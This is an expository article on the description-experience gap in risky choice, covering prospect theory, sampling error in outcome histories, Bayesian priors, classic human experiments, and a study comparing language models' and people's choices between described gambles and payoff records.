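# Described gambles and outcome histories as tests of language model risk attitudes

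## Two ways of presenting a gamble

Psychologists and economists study attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between gambles. A gamble, which some papers call a prospect, is an option with one or more possible payoffs, each with its own probability. More recently, researchers have given the same kind of choice to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. The choices depend on the payoffs, the odds, and whether the chooser reads the odds as numbers or has to infer them from a record of past payoffs.

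Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, put choices of both kinds to 20 language models and 360 people. One of their pairs, with the odds stated, runs as follows:

Option A: $5,000 with probability 0.80; otherwise nothing.

Option B: $3,500 for certain.

Here is the same pair as two records of 20 payoffs:

Option A: 5000, 5000, 0, 5000, 5000, 5000, 5000, 0, 5000, 5000, 5000, 5000, 5000, 0, 5000, 5000, 5000, 0, 5000, 5000.

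Option B: 3500, twenty times over.

The list for option A is invented, and its zeros make up exactly the expected 4 in 20. Ge and colleagues drew their lists at random, so the proportion of zeros could vary from list to list. A gamble in the first format is called a described gamble. An outcome history is a written list of past payoffs without probabilities.

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its outcomes than when they read its odds. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, consider it clear that some such gap exists, but regard its causes and exact nature as unresolved. Ge and colleagues use a narrower term, the description-history gap, for the case in which the chooser sees the whole outcome history at once.

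### Expected value and risk attitude

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Option A has an expected value of 0.80 × $5,000 + 0.20 × $0 = $4,000, which is $500 more than option B. A risk-neutral agent, the reference point in this research, maximises expected value and therefore always takes A.

A risk attitude is a tendency to prefer either a gamble or a sure amount equal to the gamble's expected value. Researchers measure it by finding the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a person values as much as the gamble. A certainty equivalent below the expected value indicates risk aversion, and one above it indicates risk seeking.

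*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) measured the certainty equivalents of gambles for 25 graduate students. Each student compared a gamble with seven sure amounts, then with seven others spaced more closely around the point where the student had switched from one option to the other. On the curves fitted to their answers, a 71% chance of $200 was worth the same as a sure $100, although its expected value is $142. The screen displayed the expected value of every gamble, so the low valuations did not come from failing to calculate it.

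A single choice gives much less information than a certainty equivalent. Someone who deliberately takes the $3,500 values the gamble at $3,500 or less and is risk-averse. Someone who takes the gamble may still be mildly risk-averse, since a person with a certainty equivalent of $3,900 would also take it.

Loss aversion and probability weighting can also shift choices away from expected value. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of equal size. The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment needed a 50% chance of winning $202 to offset a 50% chance of losing $100. Probability weighting means treating a probability as larger or smaller than it is. The students' choices implied that they overweighted low probabilities and underweighted moderate and high ones.

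### The prospect-theory formulas

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, puts these tendencies into two functions. The value function turns a payoff x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^σ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses.

When σ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. The weighting function turns a probability p into a decision weight:

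w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and when γ is somewhat below 1, the function overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. A gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value w(p) × v(x). A sure amount x has the value v(x), because w(1) is 1.

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for σ, 2.25 for λ, and for γ 0.61 with gains and 0.69 with losses. Applied to the example, they give:

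- Option B: v(3,500) = 3,500^0.88, or about 1,315.
- Option A: v(5,000) = 5,000^0.88, or about 1,799. The weight w(0.80) is about 0.607, and the product is about 1,093.

The gamble is worth about $2,840 to a person with these parameters, well under its expected value of $4,000, so they take the $3,500.

Nearly all of that discount comes from the weighting function. If the person weighted probabilities correctly and kept only the curved value function, the gamble would be worth about $3,880 and would beat the sure amount. With a straight value function and the distorted weight, it would be worth about $3,040 and would lose. So the usual explanation of risk aversion, that additional money matters less and less, does not account for this choice. The chooser treats an 80% chance as if it were about 61%. (The largest payoff in these gambles was $400, so the calculation assumes that the same curves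 hold at larger stakes.)

Turning the gains into losses reverses the prediction. An 80% chance of losing $5,000 has a value of about −2,710, and a sure loss of $3,500 has a value of about −2,960, so the same person now gambles, although the gamble loses $500 more on average. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because λ multiplies both values equally. It can change a choice only when the choice involves both gains and losses.

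The formulas so far predict the same answer every time, which neither people nor language models reliably give. Researchers therefore add a choice rule that turns the difference in value into a probability. Ge and colleagues use the logistic rule:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

where U is the overall value of an option and β governs decisiveness, meaning how consistently the chooser repeats a choice when the same question comes again. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss. As β grows, the better-valued option wins more and more often. The size of β depends on the units of money, so Ge and colleagues first divide all payoffs by the largest one. On that scale option B has a value of 0.731 and option A of 0.607. With β at 1, the person in the example would still take the gamble 47% of the time. With β at 10 the figure falls to 23%, and with β at 100 it is practically zero.

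### Three procedures that share the name "experience"

The research literature uses "experience" for procedures that demand rather different things of the chooser.

In the usual sampling procedure, described in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009), a person sees two buttons, each of which produces a random payoff from one hidden gamble. The person first presses the buttons as often as they like, at no cost, and then chooses one for a single draw that counts.

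In feedback learning, the person chooses repeatedly, often a hundred times or more, and every payoff counts from the first choice. With partial feedback, the person sees only the chosen option's payoff, so learning about the other option means giving up a turn on the one that looks better. Full feedback also shows what the rejected option would have paid, which largely removes this conflict.

In the outcome-history format, the chooser reads a list of payoffs that someone else has already collected, then decides once. Ge and colleagues preferred this format for language models because live interaction would have introduced confounding factors. Their lists contained either 20 or 100 payoffs per option.

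| Format | What a person must remember | Arithmetic | What a language model has in its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds | Nothing | Multiply payoffs by probabilities | The payoffs and their probabilities |
| Sampling, then one choice | The draws, or an impression of them | Estimate frequencies while drawing, then compare | The draws it requested, in order |
| Feedback learning | Past payoffs and its own choices | Update the comparison after each payoff | A growing record of choices and payoffs |
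| Outcome history | Nothing while the list is in view | Count or add up 20 or 100 payoffs per option | Both complete lists |

A person in a feedback experiment has to remember payoffs that are no longer on the screen. A language model can have all the payoffs in its context, the text available to it when it produces an answer, but may still fail to find the relevant ones or combine them correctly.

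Experimenters can supply that text in different ways. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran feedback learning in two versions. In one, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. In the other, each new prompt restated the full history as a list of rounds, with the choice, the payoff and the forgone payoff for each.

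Findings about choices from experience can depend on whether people drew the samples themselves. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) compared people who drew their own samples with people who received the same information without drawing it. The two groups' choices barely differed overall, but only the active samplers showed recency, the tendency to give late outcomes more influence than early ones. A language model reading a finished list of outcomes is closer to the passive observers, so results from active sampling may not apply to it.

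The formats also differ in what the chooser can know. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* makes this point about the sampling procedure. The words "for certain" rule out any other payoff from option B, whereas twenty payments of $3,500 in a row only make a different payoff unlikely. The prompt in Ge and colleagues' study introduced the lists only as "histories of past payoffs", so choosing between the options also required assuming that future payoffs would resemble past ones. A model that chooses differently when given histories may be responding reasonably to this weaker information.

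### Putting the question to a language model

Ge and colleagues sort their language models into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, have been trained to work through problems step by step before they answer. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, have been trained to follow instructions and hold a dialogue but lack that step-by-step training. The difference matters for outcome histories because a reasoning model can count the zeros, calculate an average and compare it with $3,500 before answering. One version of the prompt required a reply of only "A" or "B", which left a conversational model no room to write out any calculation.

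Researchers put an identical prompt to the same model many times because the answer can change. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of the text and usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the model always produces the most probable continuation, and higher settings make less probable ones more likely. Ge and colleagues asked each question 10 times at a temperature of 1 and recorded the share of valid answers that favoured each option. They report that using 50 repetitions made little difference to their overall results. For any single question, though, 10 answers give only a rough measure. A model that is equally likely to pick either option will favour A between three and seven times in about 89% of such sets.

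Ge and colleagues use these shares to compute a decisiveness score. They average the share of the more frequent answer over all questions, so a score of 0.5 means the model splits its answers evenly and 1 means it always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. A high score does not imply good judgement, or even attention to the payoffs, because a model that always answers "A" also scores 1. Repeating a question would not reveal this habit, but swapping the two options would, and Ge and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. This was a sensible precaution, since Horowitz and Plonsky found that their models, particularly the GPT ones, somewhat favoured whichever option came first.

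Choice rates mean something different for people than for a single model. Ge and colleagues pooled their participants' choices, so a rate of 70% could mean that seven people in ten firmly prefer an option, or that everyone is somewhat unsure. A rate of 70% from one model under one prompt describes variation in that model's own choices.

### Preference, misjudged odds and noise

Suppose a model reads the two lists at the start of this section and picks the $3,500. It may prefer certainty, taking the sure amount even though it correctly reads the chance of $5,000 as 80%. It may also have misjudged the odds. The two options have equal expected value when the chance of $5,000 is 70%, so a model that miscounts and arrives at 65% will take the $3,500 even if it always maximises expected value. Or the answer may be noise, and the model would choose the gamble on the next run of the same prompt.

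A reader can also infer the wrong odds from a list without making a mistake. If the true chance of winning $5,000 is 80%, a randomly drawn list of 20 outcomes may still contain only 13 wins, for an average payoff of $3,250. This is sampling error, the difference between the frequencies in a finite sample and the true probabilities. A reader who takes the sure amount because it exceeds that average has calculated correctly, but an analyst who scores the choice against the true 80% would record it as risk aversion.

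Noise in choices can look like a risk attitude, and averaging over many repetitions does not remove the effect. In the example, the expected-value maximiser always takes the gamble, so noise can only move its choices towards the sure amount, which looks like caution. If the sure amount were $4,500, the maximiser would always take that instead, and the same noise would look like a taste for risk. Human answers are also very noisy. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gambles in two sessions, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55.

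Noise can even make the more risk-averse of two people look less risk-averse, which is one of several obstacles to estimating risk parameters from choices. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves that, for some pairs of options, the more risk-averse person will choose the risky option more often, even if the analyst allows each person a different pattern of noise. Suppose two people choose between $3,500 for sure and a 50% chance of $5,000, with payoffs in plain dollars, no probability weighting and β at 0.01 for both. Both prefer the sure amount. The one with σ at 0.88 takes the gamble about 2% of the time, while the one with σ at 0.5, who is far more risk-averse, takes it about 44% of the time. The lower exponent shrinks the difference in value between the options, so noise largely determines the choice.

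Asking for more than a single choice can separate some of these explanations. Repeating the prompt measures noise, and asking for the estimated odds shows whether the chooser has misread the record. Hertwig and Erev report that, in studies that asked for such estimates, people's estimates for rare events were accurate or slightly too high relative to what they had seen, but their choices gave those events too little weight.

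## What a finite record of outcomes reveals about a gamble

Because of sampling error, a risk-neutral agent that never makes a mistake can choose one gamble when it reads the odds and the other when it reads a list of past outcomes for each. If every draw is independent, both within a list and between the two lists, how often this happens follows from probability theory alone.

### Rare outcomes in short records

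If an outcome has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n draws is (1 − p)^n. An outcome with a 10% probability is therefore absent from about 12% of 20-draw histories (0.90^20). With 100 draws, the chance of missing it falls to about 1 in 38,000. A record needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of including such an outcome, and 119 draws if the outcome's probability is 2.5%.

Even if the outcome does appear, it may appear too rarely or too often. The chance of exactly k appearances in n draws is

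P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k appearances among n draws. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, apply this binomial formula to 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome. They expect 285 people to see it twice, which is the correct proportion, while 392 see it once or never and 323 see it three times or more.

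Too few appearances are more common than too many because the count can fall at most 2 below its expected value of 2 but can rise as much as 18 above it. Histories with too few appearances fall short by 1.3 on average, while those with too many exceed the expected count by 1.6. Since the average over all histories must equal 2, the overshoots have to be less frequent. With 100 draws the imbalance is much smaller, and about 45% of histories contain too few appearances and 42% too many.

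Finite records usually under-represent rare outcomes, but there are exceptions when the expected count is not a whole number. In 19 draws, a 10% outcome should appear 1.9 times, so even two appearances are too many. By that strict definition, 58% of histories over-represent the outcome, though most only slightly. Under-representation is much stronger in very short records. With six draws or fewer, more than half of all histories omit the outcome altogether. This makes the option look worse than it is if the missing outcome is a large gain, and safer if it is a large loss.

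### How often the averages reverse the true order

*A normative inference approach for optimal sample sizes in decisions from experience* (Ostwald, Starke and Hertwig, 2015) treats the choice between two outcome histories as a problem of statistical inference. Under this approach, a risk-neutral reader estimates the expected value of each option and takes the higher one. The simplest estimate is the average of the listed payoffs.

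In a choice between $3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of $5,000, each win in a 20-draw history adds $250 to the gamble's average payoff. That average equals the sure amount at 14 wins and is lower at 13 or fewer. The chance of exactly 14 wins is 10.9%, and the chance of 13 or fewer is 8.7%. In a 100-draw history, the average equals the sure amount at 70 wins, and the chance of fewer than 70 is only 0.6%.

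When both options are risky, the calculation has to cover every combination of wins. Suppose option A pays $7 with probability 0.10 and option B pays $4 with probability 0.20, and let X and Y be the number of wins for A and B. B has the higher expected value, so the observed averages reverse the true order whenever 7X is greater than 4Y. The chance of a reversal is the sum of P(X) × P(Y) over all such combinations. The same method gives the figures for $100 at 0.33 against $96 at 0.34.

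| Pair (A against B) | Expected values | Draws per option | True order | Tie | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 at 0.33 against $96 at 0.34 | $33.00 and $32.64 | 20 | 54.0% | under 0.01% | 46.0% |
| | | 100 | 52.9% | 0.02% | 47.0% |
| $5,000 at 0.80 against $3,500 for sure | $4,000 and $3,500 | 20 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| | | 100 | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| $7 at 0.10 against $4 at 0.20 | $0.70 and $0.80 | 20 | 58.0% | 0.6% | 41.4% |
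| | | 100 | 64.6% | 1.3% | 34.0% |

The same percentages apply when all the payoffs are losses, because changing the signs reverses the true order and the sample order together.

The pairs differ so much because random variation in the payoffs can hide a difference in expected value. Over 20 draws, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about $447 for the pair with the sure amount, where the true difference is $500. For the $7 and $4 pair, the standard deviation is $0.59 and the true difference is only $0.10. If the list for A contains the expected two wins and the list for B contains three wins instead of the expected four, A has the higher average, $0.70 to $0.60.

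For the $100 and $96 pair, the standard deviation is about $15 and the true difference is 36 cents, so picking the option with the higher average is little better than tossing a coin. Going from 20 to 100 draws even makes reversals slightly more common. In 20 draws, A has the higher average when both options have the same number of wins (unless both have none), and one extra win puts B ahead. In 100 draws, B usually needs two extra wins, but the numbers of wins also vary more, and the net effect is that B comes out ahead slightly more often. Much longer histories do reduce the error rate, but getting it down to 5% takes around 89,000 draws per option, compared with about 1,900 for the $7 and $4 pair.

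Short histories also tend to exaggerate the difference between options. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010) call this the amplification effect in *Decisions from experience*. In 20-draw histories of the $100 and $96 pair, the averages typically differ by around $12, over 30 times the true difference, so a reader may see a clear winner between two almost equal gambles. A language model that always gives the same answer to such a history may be responding to this exaggerated difference.

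### Two scoring standards

An analyst can call a choice correct if it has the higher expected value under the true odds, or if it has the higher average in the history shown. The two standards agree when the odds are stated, but they conflict whenever the option with the lower expected value has the higher average in the history.

A reader who always picked the higher average, and tossed a coin when the averages tied, would never make an error by the sample standard. Averaged over the three pairs, the same reader would score 66% on 20-draw histories and 72% on 100-draw histories by the true-odds standard, but 100% when given the stated odds. An analyst who used only the true odds would therefore find a gap of 28 to 34 percentage points between descriptions and histories, even though the reader's ability and attitude to risk are the same in both formats.

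These apparent errors can also resemble a familiar bias. In the pair with the sure amount, the reader takes the $3,500 in about 14% of 20-draw histories, counting half of the ties, and so looks slightly risk-averse. If the payoffs are losses, the reader instead takes the gamble in about 14% of histories and looks slightly risk-seeking. Sampling error alone produces this reversal, which prospect theory also predicts for this pair.

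Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, give a more extreme case. One option pays 32 points with probability 0.025, and the other pays 3 points with probability 0.25. The first has the higher expected value, 0.80 against 0.75. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 73 of them will see only zeros from the first and at least one win from the second. Their natural choice is the second option, because they have no way of knowing that the first can pay 32 points. Scored against the true odds, however, that choice counts as giving the rare outcome too little weight.

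The true-odds standard can also count a choice as correct when the history doesn't support it. Suppose a model reads a history with only 13 wins of $5,000 in 20 draws and still takes the gamble over the sure $3,500. This choice is correct by the true odds, but the model may have miscounted the wins or may favor risk.

The sample standard is appropriate for testing whether a model can read a record and act on it, and the true odds for measuring how much money its choices will earn on average. Ge and colleagues used all three pairs in their experiment but do not specify which standard their expected-value maximiser follows when the options are histories.

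An experimenter can also prevent the conflict by setting the stated odds to match the frequencies in a particular sample, a method called yoking. A history with 13 wins in 20 would then be paired with a stated 65% chance of $5,000. Alternatively, the experimenter can write histories whose proportions exactly match the stated odds. Twenty draws are enough for the $5,000 gamble, which needs 16 wins, but not for the $100 and $96 pair, because a probability of 0.33 would require 6.6 wins. With 100 draws, 33 and 34 wins represent both options exactly.

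### What a Bayesian would add

Even when the frequencies match, someone who reads "65%" knows the probability, while someone who counts 13 wins in 20 draws has only an estimate of it. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) measure this difference in information in *Sample decisions with description and experience*. They use Bayes' theorem, which combines a sample with a prior, the beliefs held before seeing it. They assume a uniform prior, under which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After k wins in n draws, the updated belief about the probability follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1.

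In their example, a manager can keep an old product that returns $2 million for sure or launch a new one that returns either $12 million or nothing. She has seen one success in five launches. The old product is better if the true chance of success is below one in six, and she should give this a probability of 26%. If she were told that the chance of success was exactly 20%, that probability would be zero. By the same calculation, a history of 13 wins of $5,000 in 20 draws leaves a 28% chance that the gamble is better than a sure $3,500. If the chance of winning were stated as 65%, that probability would also be zero.

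This remaining doubt doesn't by itself affect a risk-neutral agent, who needs only the average of the updated belief. But because of it, someone who dislikes unknown odds may choose differently in the two formats, even when the observed frequencies exactly match the stated probabilities.

The prior can change a risk-neutral agent's choice, however, because it changes the estimate. With a beta prior that has parameters α and β, the estimated chance of winning is

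(k + α) / (n + α + β).

*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* uses this formula for its optimal chooser. The prior has the same effect as adding α wins and β losses to the record, and the uniform prior adds one of each. Aydogan (2016) points out that updating from a prior that expresses ignorance gives an infrequent outcome a probability higher than its observed frequency. An analyst who compared the agent's choices with the raw frequencies could mistake this for overweighting of rare events.

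The effect is large enough to change the choice between a 0.10 chance of $7 and a 0.20 chance of $4. Suppose both 20-draw histories match the true odds exactly, with two wins for the first option and four for the second. The uniform prior raises the estimated probabilities to 3/22 and 5/22, which makes the first option worth an estimated $0.95 and the second $0.91. The Bayesian therefore takes the first, even though the second has the higher true expected value and the higher sample average. Over all possible 20-draw histories of this pair, a Bayesian with a uniform prior chooses the worse option 52% of the time and is indifferent in another 2%. This agent chooses badly because a uniform prior makes a 90% chance of winning as plausible as a 10% chance.

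Another common prior for expressing ignorance sets α and β to 0.5. Given the same two representative histories, a Bayesian with this prior values the options at $0.83 and $0.86 and prefers the second. Two Bayesians who reason correctly can therefore disagree about the same record, so an analyst who wants a Bayesian reference agent has to specify its prior.

The prior also has to cover payoffs that never appeared. Suppose the $5,000 gamble won 14 times in 20, for an average of $3,500, the same as the sure amount. A uniform prior lowers the gamble's estimated value to $3,409, so a Bayesian who assumes the other option always pays $3,500 will prefer that option. A Bayesian who applies the same prior to both options, allowing the other option to pay either $3,500 or nothing, values that option at $3,341 and takes the gamble.

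The prior has less influence when the record is longer. With 100 draws and exactly representative histories, a uniform prior gives expected values of $0.75 for the $7 option and $0.82 for the $4 option, so the $4 option again ranks higher, as it does under the stated odds.

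## Experiments with people

Psychologists have found that people choose differently when a gamble is described to them than when they learn about it from a history of outcomes. Sampling error can cause this difference even when people use the sample perfectly. They may also forget draws, give some draws extra weight, or dislike odds they had to infer. Psychologists have spent more than twenty years trying to separate these influences.

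### The original experiments

In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev published an experiment in which people chose between two buttons and learned from feedback. In one problem, as Hertwig and colleagues describe it, one button paid $4 with probability 0.80 and otherwise nothing, while the other always paid $3. People chose the risky button 63% of the time. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky had told people the odds in an equivalent choice, and only 20% took the gamble.

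The rare outcome in this problem is the 20% chance of winning nothing. People who learned from feedback chose as if that chance mattered less than it should, and people who read the odds chose as if it mattered more. But the two studies also differed in that Barron and Erev's participants chose many times and Kahneman and Tversky's chose only once.

Hertwig and colleagues therefore removed the repetition. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the odds on a screen, and the other half used the sampling procedure, drawing freely before making a single choice. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. Students earned 2 cents per point on top of a $4.50 fee.

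| Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Chose the higher expected value: stated odds | Chose the higher expected value: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points at 0.80 | 3 points for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 4 points at 0.20 | 3 points at 0.25 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 points for sure | Lose 32 points at 0.10 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 points for sure | Lose 4 points at 0.80 | 28% | 56% |
| 32 points at 0.10 | 3 points for sure | 48% | 20% |
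| 32 points at 0.025 | 3 points at 0.25 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differ by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem the difference is in the direction expected if samplers gave rare outcomes less weight than readers did, although it could easily be due to chance in the choice between 4 points with probability 0.20 and 3 points with probability 0.25. The samplers' choice rates also correlated at 0.93 with those of Barron and Erev's participants, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on repeated choice.

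The results show underweighting by the samplers more clearly than overweighting by the readers. Given a choice between 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of 32 points, readers split almost evenly, so they did not clearly give the 10% too much weight. Only a fifth of the samplers took the gamble, and this accounts for most of the difference between the groups on that problem.

### The size of the gap

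*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from the sampling procedure. In these data sets, 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience and, for comparison, 2,208 people made 31,353 choices from stated odds.

The gap between people who sampled outcomes and people who read descriptions was measured in two ways. The first measure is how often people chose as if they overweighted the rarest outcome, either by taking an option with a rare good outcome or by avoiding one with a rare bad outcome. Samplers did this 9.7 percentage points less often than readers. The second measure is how often choices matched the predictions of prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, which overweight rare outcomes. On this measure the gap was 13.4 points. The gap appeared in 21 of 33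 data sets by the first measure and in 29 of 35 by the second.

These averages combine types of problem with very different results. When one of the options was a sure amount, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, the first measure showed almost no gap and the second a much smaller one. The measures disagree partly because the first is based only on the less likely win, even when both options offer fairly unlikely wins, as in a choice between a 0.20 chance of 4 points and a 0.25 chance of 3 points. Two studies supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options, so this result depends heavily on the problems they used. Even so, the absence of a gap between two risky options would not be unusual in people, which matters when interpreting comparisons such as the one Ge and colleagues made between language models and 360 human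 participants.

The gap was not detectably different when people earned money from their choices. Practice reduced it somewhat, as the gap was smaller on problems that came later in a session.

Hertwig and colleagues' 36-point difference now looks unusually high. In the two problems with an 80% gamble, 49 of their 50 samples contained fewer zeros than expected from the odds. With seven independent draws, about the median number per option, roughly 58% of samples should. The cause isn't clear, but samples with so few zeros would have made the 4-point gamble look better than it was and inflated the difference from the readers' choices.

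Whether people choose worse from experience than from descriptions depends on the standard used to judge them. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, samplers chose the option that was better by the true odds 41% of the time, averaged over the six problems, and readers did so 51% of the time. Samplers do better than readers if they are judged by the average payoffs they saw. In the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled, readers typically chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. Samplers chose the option with the higher observed average 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% of the time when they had missed at least one. Missing an outcome often makes the choice easy, because an option that has produced only zeros is easy to reject.

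### Gains and losses without rare outcomes

Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch reported in 2011 that people's choices differed between the formats even when every risky option was an even bet, so the format can matter without rare outcomes. In *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch repeated the experiment with 256 students and added memory tests.

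Every student made both kinds of choice. In the description blocks, they chose between a sure gain of 20 points and a 50% chance of gaining 40, or between a sure loss of 20 and a 50% chance of losing 40. In the experience blocks, they faced the same gambles as pictures of doors and saw the result each time they opened one. Someone who has bad luck with a door early on may avoid it and never find out that it is better than it seemed. Madan and colleagues therefore included trials with only one door, so that everyone kept seeing the results of all four.

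After 18 inattentive students were excluded, the rest showed opposite patterns in the two formats. With stated odds, they gambled 8.7 percentage points more often on losses than on gains, which is the usual finding. With the doors, they gambled 9.7 points more often on gains than on losses. Loss aversion can't explain either pattern, because each choice involved only gains or only losses. A curved value function can't explain the reversal, because the payoffs were the same in both formats.

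Madan and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory. When they asked students for the first outcome that came to mind for each risky door, more named the extreme result, a gain or loss of 40 points, than named zero. They also judged the extreme results to have occurred more often than the zeros, although the two were equally likely. Students who first thought of the 40-point gain had opened the risky gain door 37 percentage points more often than those who thought of zero. Those who first thought of the 40-point loss had opened the risky loss door 29 percentage points less often.

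It is harder to tell whether memory influenced the choices or the reverse, because the memory tests came after the choices. Someone who opens the risky gain door more often also sees more 40-point wins, which could make those wins easier to remember. Madan and colleagues controlled for the outcomes each person had seen and for the person's risk-taking with stated odds, and the partial correlations were still 0.40 for gains and −0.29 for losses. But a person who likes a door for some other reason may also remember its wins better.

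If people do remember extreme outcomes better, this counteracts underweighting in problems such as the 10% chance of 32 points, where the rare outcome is also the best one. Someone who has seen the 32 may overestimate how often it came up. In small samples, however, people often never see the 32, so this effect cannot occur.

Although the format shifted most people's choices, individual attitudes to risk were fairly stable across formats. Students who gambled more with stated odds also gambled more with the doors (a correlation of 0.51).

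### How loss-averse people are

Richard Thaler and colleagues tested loss aversion in repeated choice by having people divide investments between a simulated bond and a simulated stock, a task described in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions* (Erev, Ert and Yechiam, 2008). The stock's average return was four times the bond's, but its returns varied widely and were often negative. Participants received no description of the returns and had to learn them from a graph that appeared after each trial. They put about 60% of their investments in the bond.

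That could be loss aversion or a dislike of variation. To tell these apart, Thaler and colleagues ran a second version in which they added a constant to every payoff, so that the stock could no longer lose money. The variation stayed the same, but participants invested more in the stock. The researchers took this as evidence for loss aversion.

Adding a constant also moves the payoffs further from zero, where a difference of a given size matters less under diminishing sensitivity, the other explanation in the title of Erev, Ert and Yechiam's paper. Suppose the bond always pays 0.25, while the stock either gains 6 or loses 4 with equal chances, for an average of 1. A person who isn't loss-averse (λ = 1) but has a strongly curved value function (σ = 0.5) values the stock at 0.22 and the bond at 0.50, and so prefers the bond. With 10 added to every payoff, the values become 3.22 for the stock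 and 3.20 for the bond, and the preference reverses. The experiment alone therefore doesn't show that losses count for more than gains. However, this explanation needs much stronger curvature than Tversky and Kahneman found. At their estimate of 0.88 for σ, the same person would take the stock in both versions.

Researchers also disagree about how loss-averse people are when they read the odds. Many authors treated a λ of about 2, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate, as a fact about human beings, but three meta-analytic estimates now give very different averages. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer combined several hundred published estimates from many kinds of study and got 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart included only choices between risky options and got 1.31. The lowest estimate, 1.07, is close to no loss aversion. To accept a 50% chance of losing $100, someone with a linear value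 function who weights the probabilities of gains and losses alike would need an equal chance of winning $196, $131 or $107, respectively.

The choice of gambles may explain some of the spread. Many experiments offer gains up to twice as large as the losses, so a $20 loss is among the worst results while a $20 gain is mid-sized. A participant who judges each amount against the others in the experiment will therefore look loss-averse. Walasek and Stewart had earlier shown that loss aversion could disappear or reverse when they changed the ranges of gains and losses.

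Whether a language model seems "human-like" can depend on which of the three estimates it is compared with. A model with a fitted λ of 1.5 is less loss-averse than the average person by the highest estimate and more loss-averse by the other two.

### How much of the gap sampling error explains

People in sampling experiments draw few samples. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students drew a median of 15 times from the two options combined. As a result, 18 of the 25 who could have won 32 points with a probability of 0.10 never saw the 32. In the larger pool that Wulff and colleagues analysed, the median was 20 draws. People missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases, and the frequencies they saw exactly matched the true probabilities in only 1%.

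People's choices were closely related to the outcomes they had seen. In the study by Hertwig and colleagues, students who had seen a rare good outcome less often than expected from its probability chose the option containing it 23% of the time, compared with 58% when they had seen it at least as often as expected. For rare bad outcomes, the corresponding rates were 92% and 50%.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap came from these unrepresentative samples rather than from a different way of weighing outcomes. In Hertwig and colleagues' data, they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies people had seen. Cubitt and colleagues report that ordinary prospect theory, with its overweighting of small probabilities, then explained the overall pattern of choices well enough. People's judgments of the probabilities also followed their samples closely, with a correlation of 0.97.

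If sampling error fully explained the gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience, the gap would vanish whenever both groups had the same numbers. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes the resulting dispute over whether decisions from experience need a separate theory. Researchers have tried several ways of reducing or removing sampling error, and Wulff and colleagues collected the gaps that remained.

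| Method | Remaining gap (percentage points) | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Stated odds copied from each person's sample | 4.8 and 10 | Some choices become trivial |
| Higher payments, to encourage longer sampling | 13 | Some sampling error remains |
| A fixed large sample, such as 100 draws | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 | People can't stop when they want to |
| A large sample drawn without replacement | 18.7 and 22.7 | Earlier draws affect later ones |
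| Computer-controlled draws that keep close to the true odds | 4.1 and 26.1 | Earlier draws affect later ones |
| Only those trials in which the sample matched the odds | 3.5 | Most of the data drop out |

With sampling error removed, the weighted average gap is 14.8 points. Most studies use a sure option, and the normal gap for those problems is about 20 points, so the remaining gap is smaller but still substantial. The 9.7 points that Wulff and colleagues found overall is a less suitable comparison because it includes many choices between two risky options, where there is hardly any gap.

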